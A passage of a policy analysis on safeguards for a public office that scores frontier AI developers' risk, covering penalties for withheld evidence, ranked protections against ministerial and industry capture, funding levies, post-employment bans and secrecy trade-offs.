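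The office can also use its scoring method to discourage developers from withholding evidence. If a developer hides results that would put its risk at 8 percent, and the office fills the gap with the middle of the plausible range, it will publish 5 percent, and the developer will look three points safer than it is. If the office's published rule is to assume the worst plausible figure when a developer refuses to cooperate, it will publish 9 percent. Any developer whose true figure is below 9 percent would do better to open its files.

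Such a rule would be unfair to a developer protecting a real trade secret. The FRONTIER Act reasonably addresses this by letting verifiers read unredacted material under security conditions that the developer sets. The same conditions are harder on critics of the industry in the yearly audit, where the developer may restrict note-taking and require auditors to read files on its premises. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding six months later.

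### A ranking for each threat

Against governments, the safeguards would matter in roughly this order:

1. A head whom ministers cannot choose or remove alone. In the United States this means an office under Congress that does no licensing.
2. A legal duty to publish on fixed dates, by a method that the office has published before each test.
3. Multi-year funding. It comes below the head because other politicians stopped or reversed the North American budget cuts, although a young office would have fewer friends than the CBO.
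4. Several scorers, drawn by lot.
5. A right of access to developers' evidence. It does little against a minister unless the government holds the evidence itself, as it might with classified tests.

The order against developers is different:

1. A right of access with a duty to volunteer, penalties that grow with the company's revenue, and protection for whistleblowers.
2. Taking the choice and payment of the scorer out of the developer's hands.
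3. Limits on shareholdings, gifts and later jobs.
4. Enough money to pay specialists and defend lawsuits.
5. A protected head, since a developer can normally reach the head only by lobbying the government.

The first list's top choice, protecting the office's head, is the most open to argument. The CBO has done well without that protection, and the American jobs figures survived a dismissal, at least at first, so someone could fairly put the duty to publish first. But an AI office would not have a method as settled as theirs for years.

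The second list is based mainly on METR's experience and on reasoning about incentives, because no public office has yet forced a large developer to hand over evidence for a published score.

If legislators could secure only two safeguards for a new office, the best choices would be access to developers' information and a duty to publish. With both, the office would tell the public something useful even if a minister could fire its head, at least until the minister did so. Without guaranteed access, even a head protected from dismissal would mostly report what developers chose to show.

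### Where one protection weakens another

Industry fees create the clearest conflict of interest. They free the office from relying on a minister for its budget but make it depend on the companies it scores. If the office cost $100 million a year and developers paid in proportion to their revenue, a company with 40 percent of the industry's revenue would pay $40 million. By disputing its bill in court, it could hold up that money while its own score was pending. Charging for each assessment would be worse, because the office would earn more by clearing models quickly and keeping developers happy.

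A compulsory levy avoids most of this if companies must pay before they can dispute the bill, and if the money goes into a public fund that pays the office a sum fixed for several years. Developers then couldn't withhold payment from the office. The government could still interfere through other controls, as Spain's finance ministry can through its say over new posts at AIReF.

Evaluators who work inside companies raise a similar difficulty. They see much more than visitors do, but after a year alongside the engineers they may find it harder to write a damning report. Moving them between companies every few months would help, though each newcomer would need weeks to learn the systems.

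Strict rules on later employment protect an office from developers but make hiring harder. If a developer would pay an analyst $500,000 a year more than the office does, a two-year ban on joining one costs that analyst up to $1 million. Few people can do the work, and such a ban would deter some of them from applying. A ban of six months to a year for ordinary staff, with a longer one for the head and whoever signs the scores, would deter fewer. An office that paid more could set stricter rules and still recruit, so a minister who cut its budget would also make it easier for developers to hire its staff.

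Secrecy can serve both developers and ministers. The July FRONTIER text exempts verifiers' reports and supporting material held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. Developers are more likely to cooperate with an office that cannot leak their secrets to rivals. But journalists could not use such requests to find out whether an Under Secretary had ignored a verifier's warning.

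Independence from ministers can also make developers more willing to share evidence. A company will hesitate to share its files with officials if they might pass them to a politician who dislikes the company or favors a competitor. The OBR's founders wanted its independence to convince the public, but an AI office would need to convince developers too. A law that barred the office from giving developers' secrets to ministers would remove one of their better excuses for refusing access. But ministers would then have to act on a score without seeing the evidence for it, so they would have another reason to want a head of the office they can trust.
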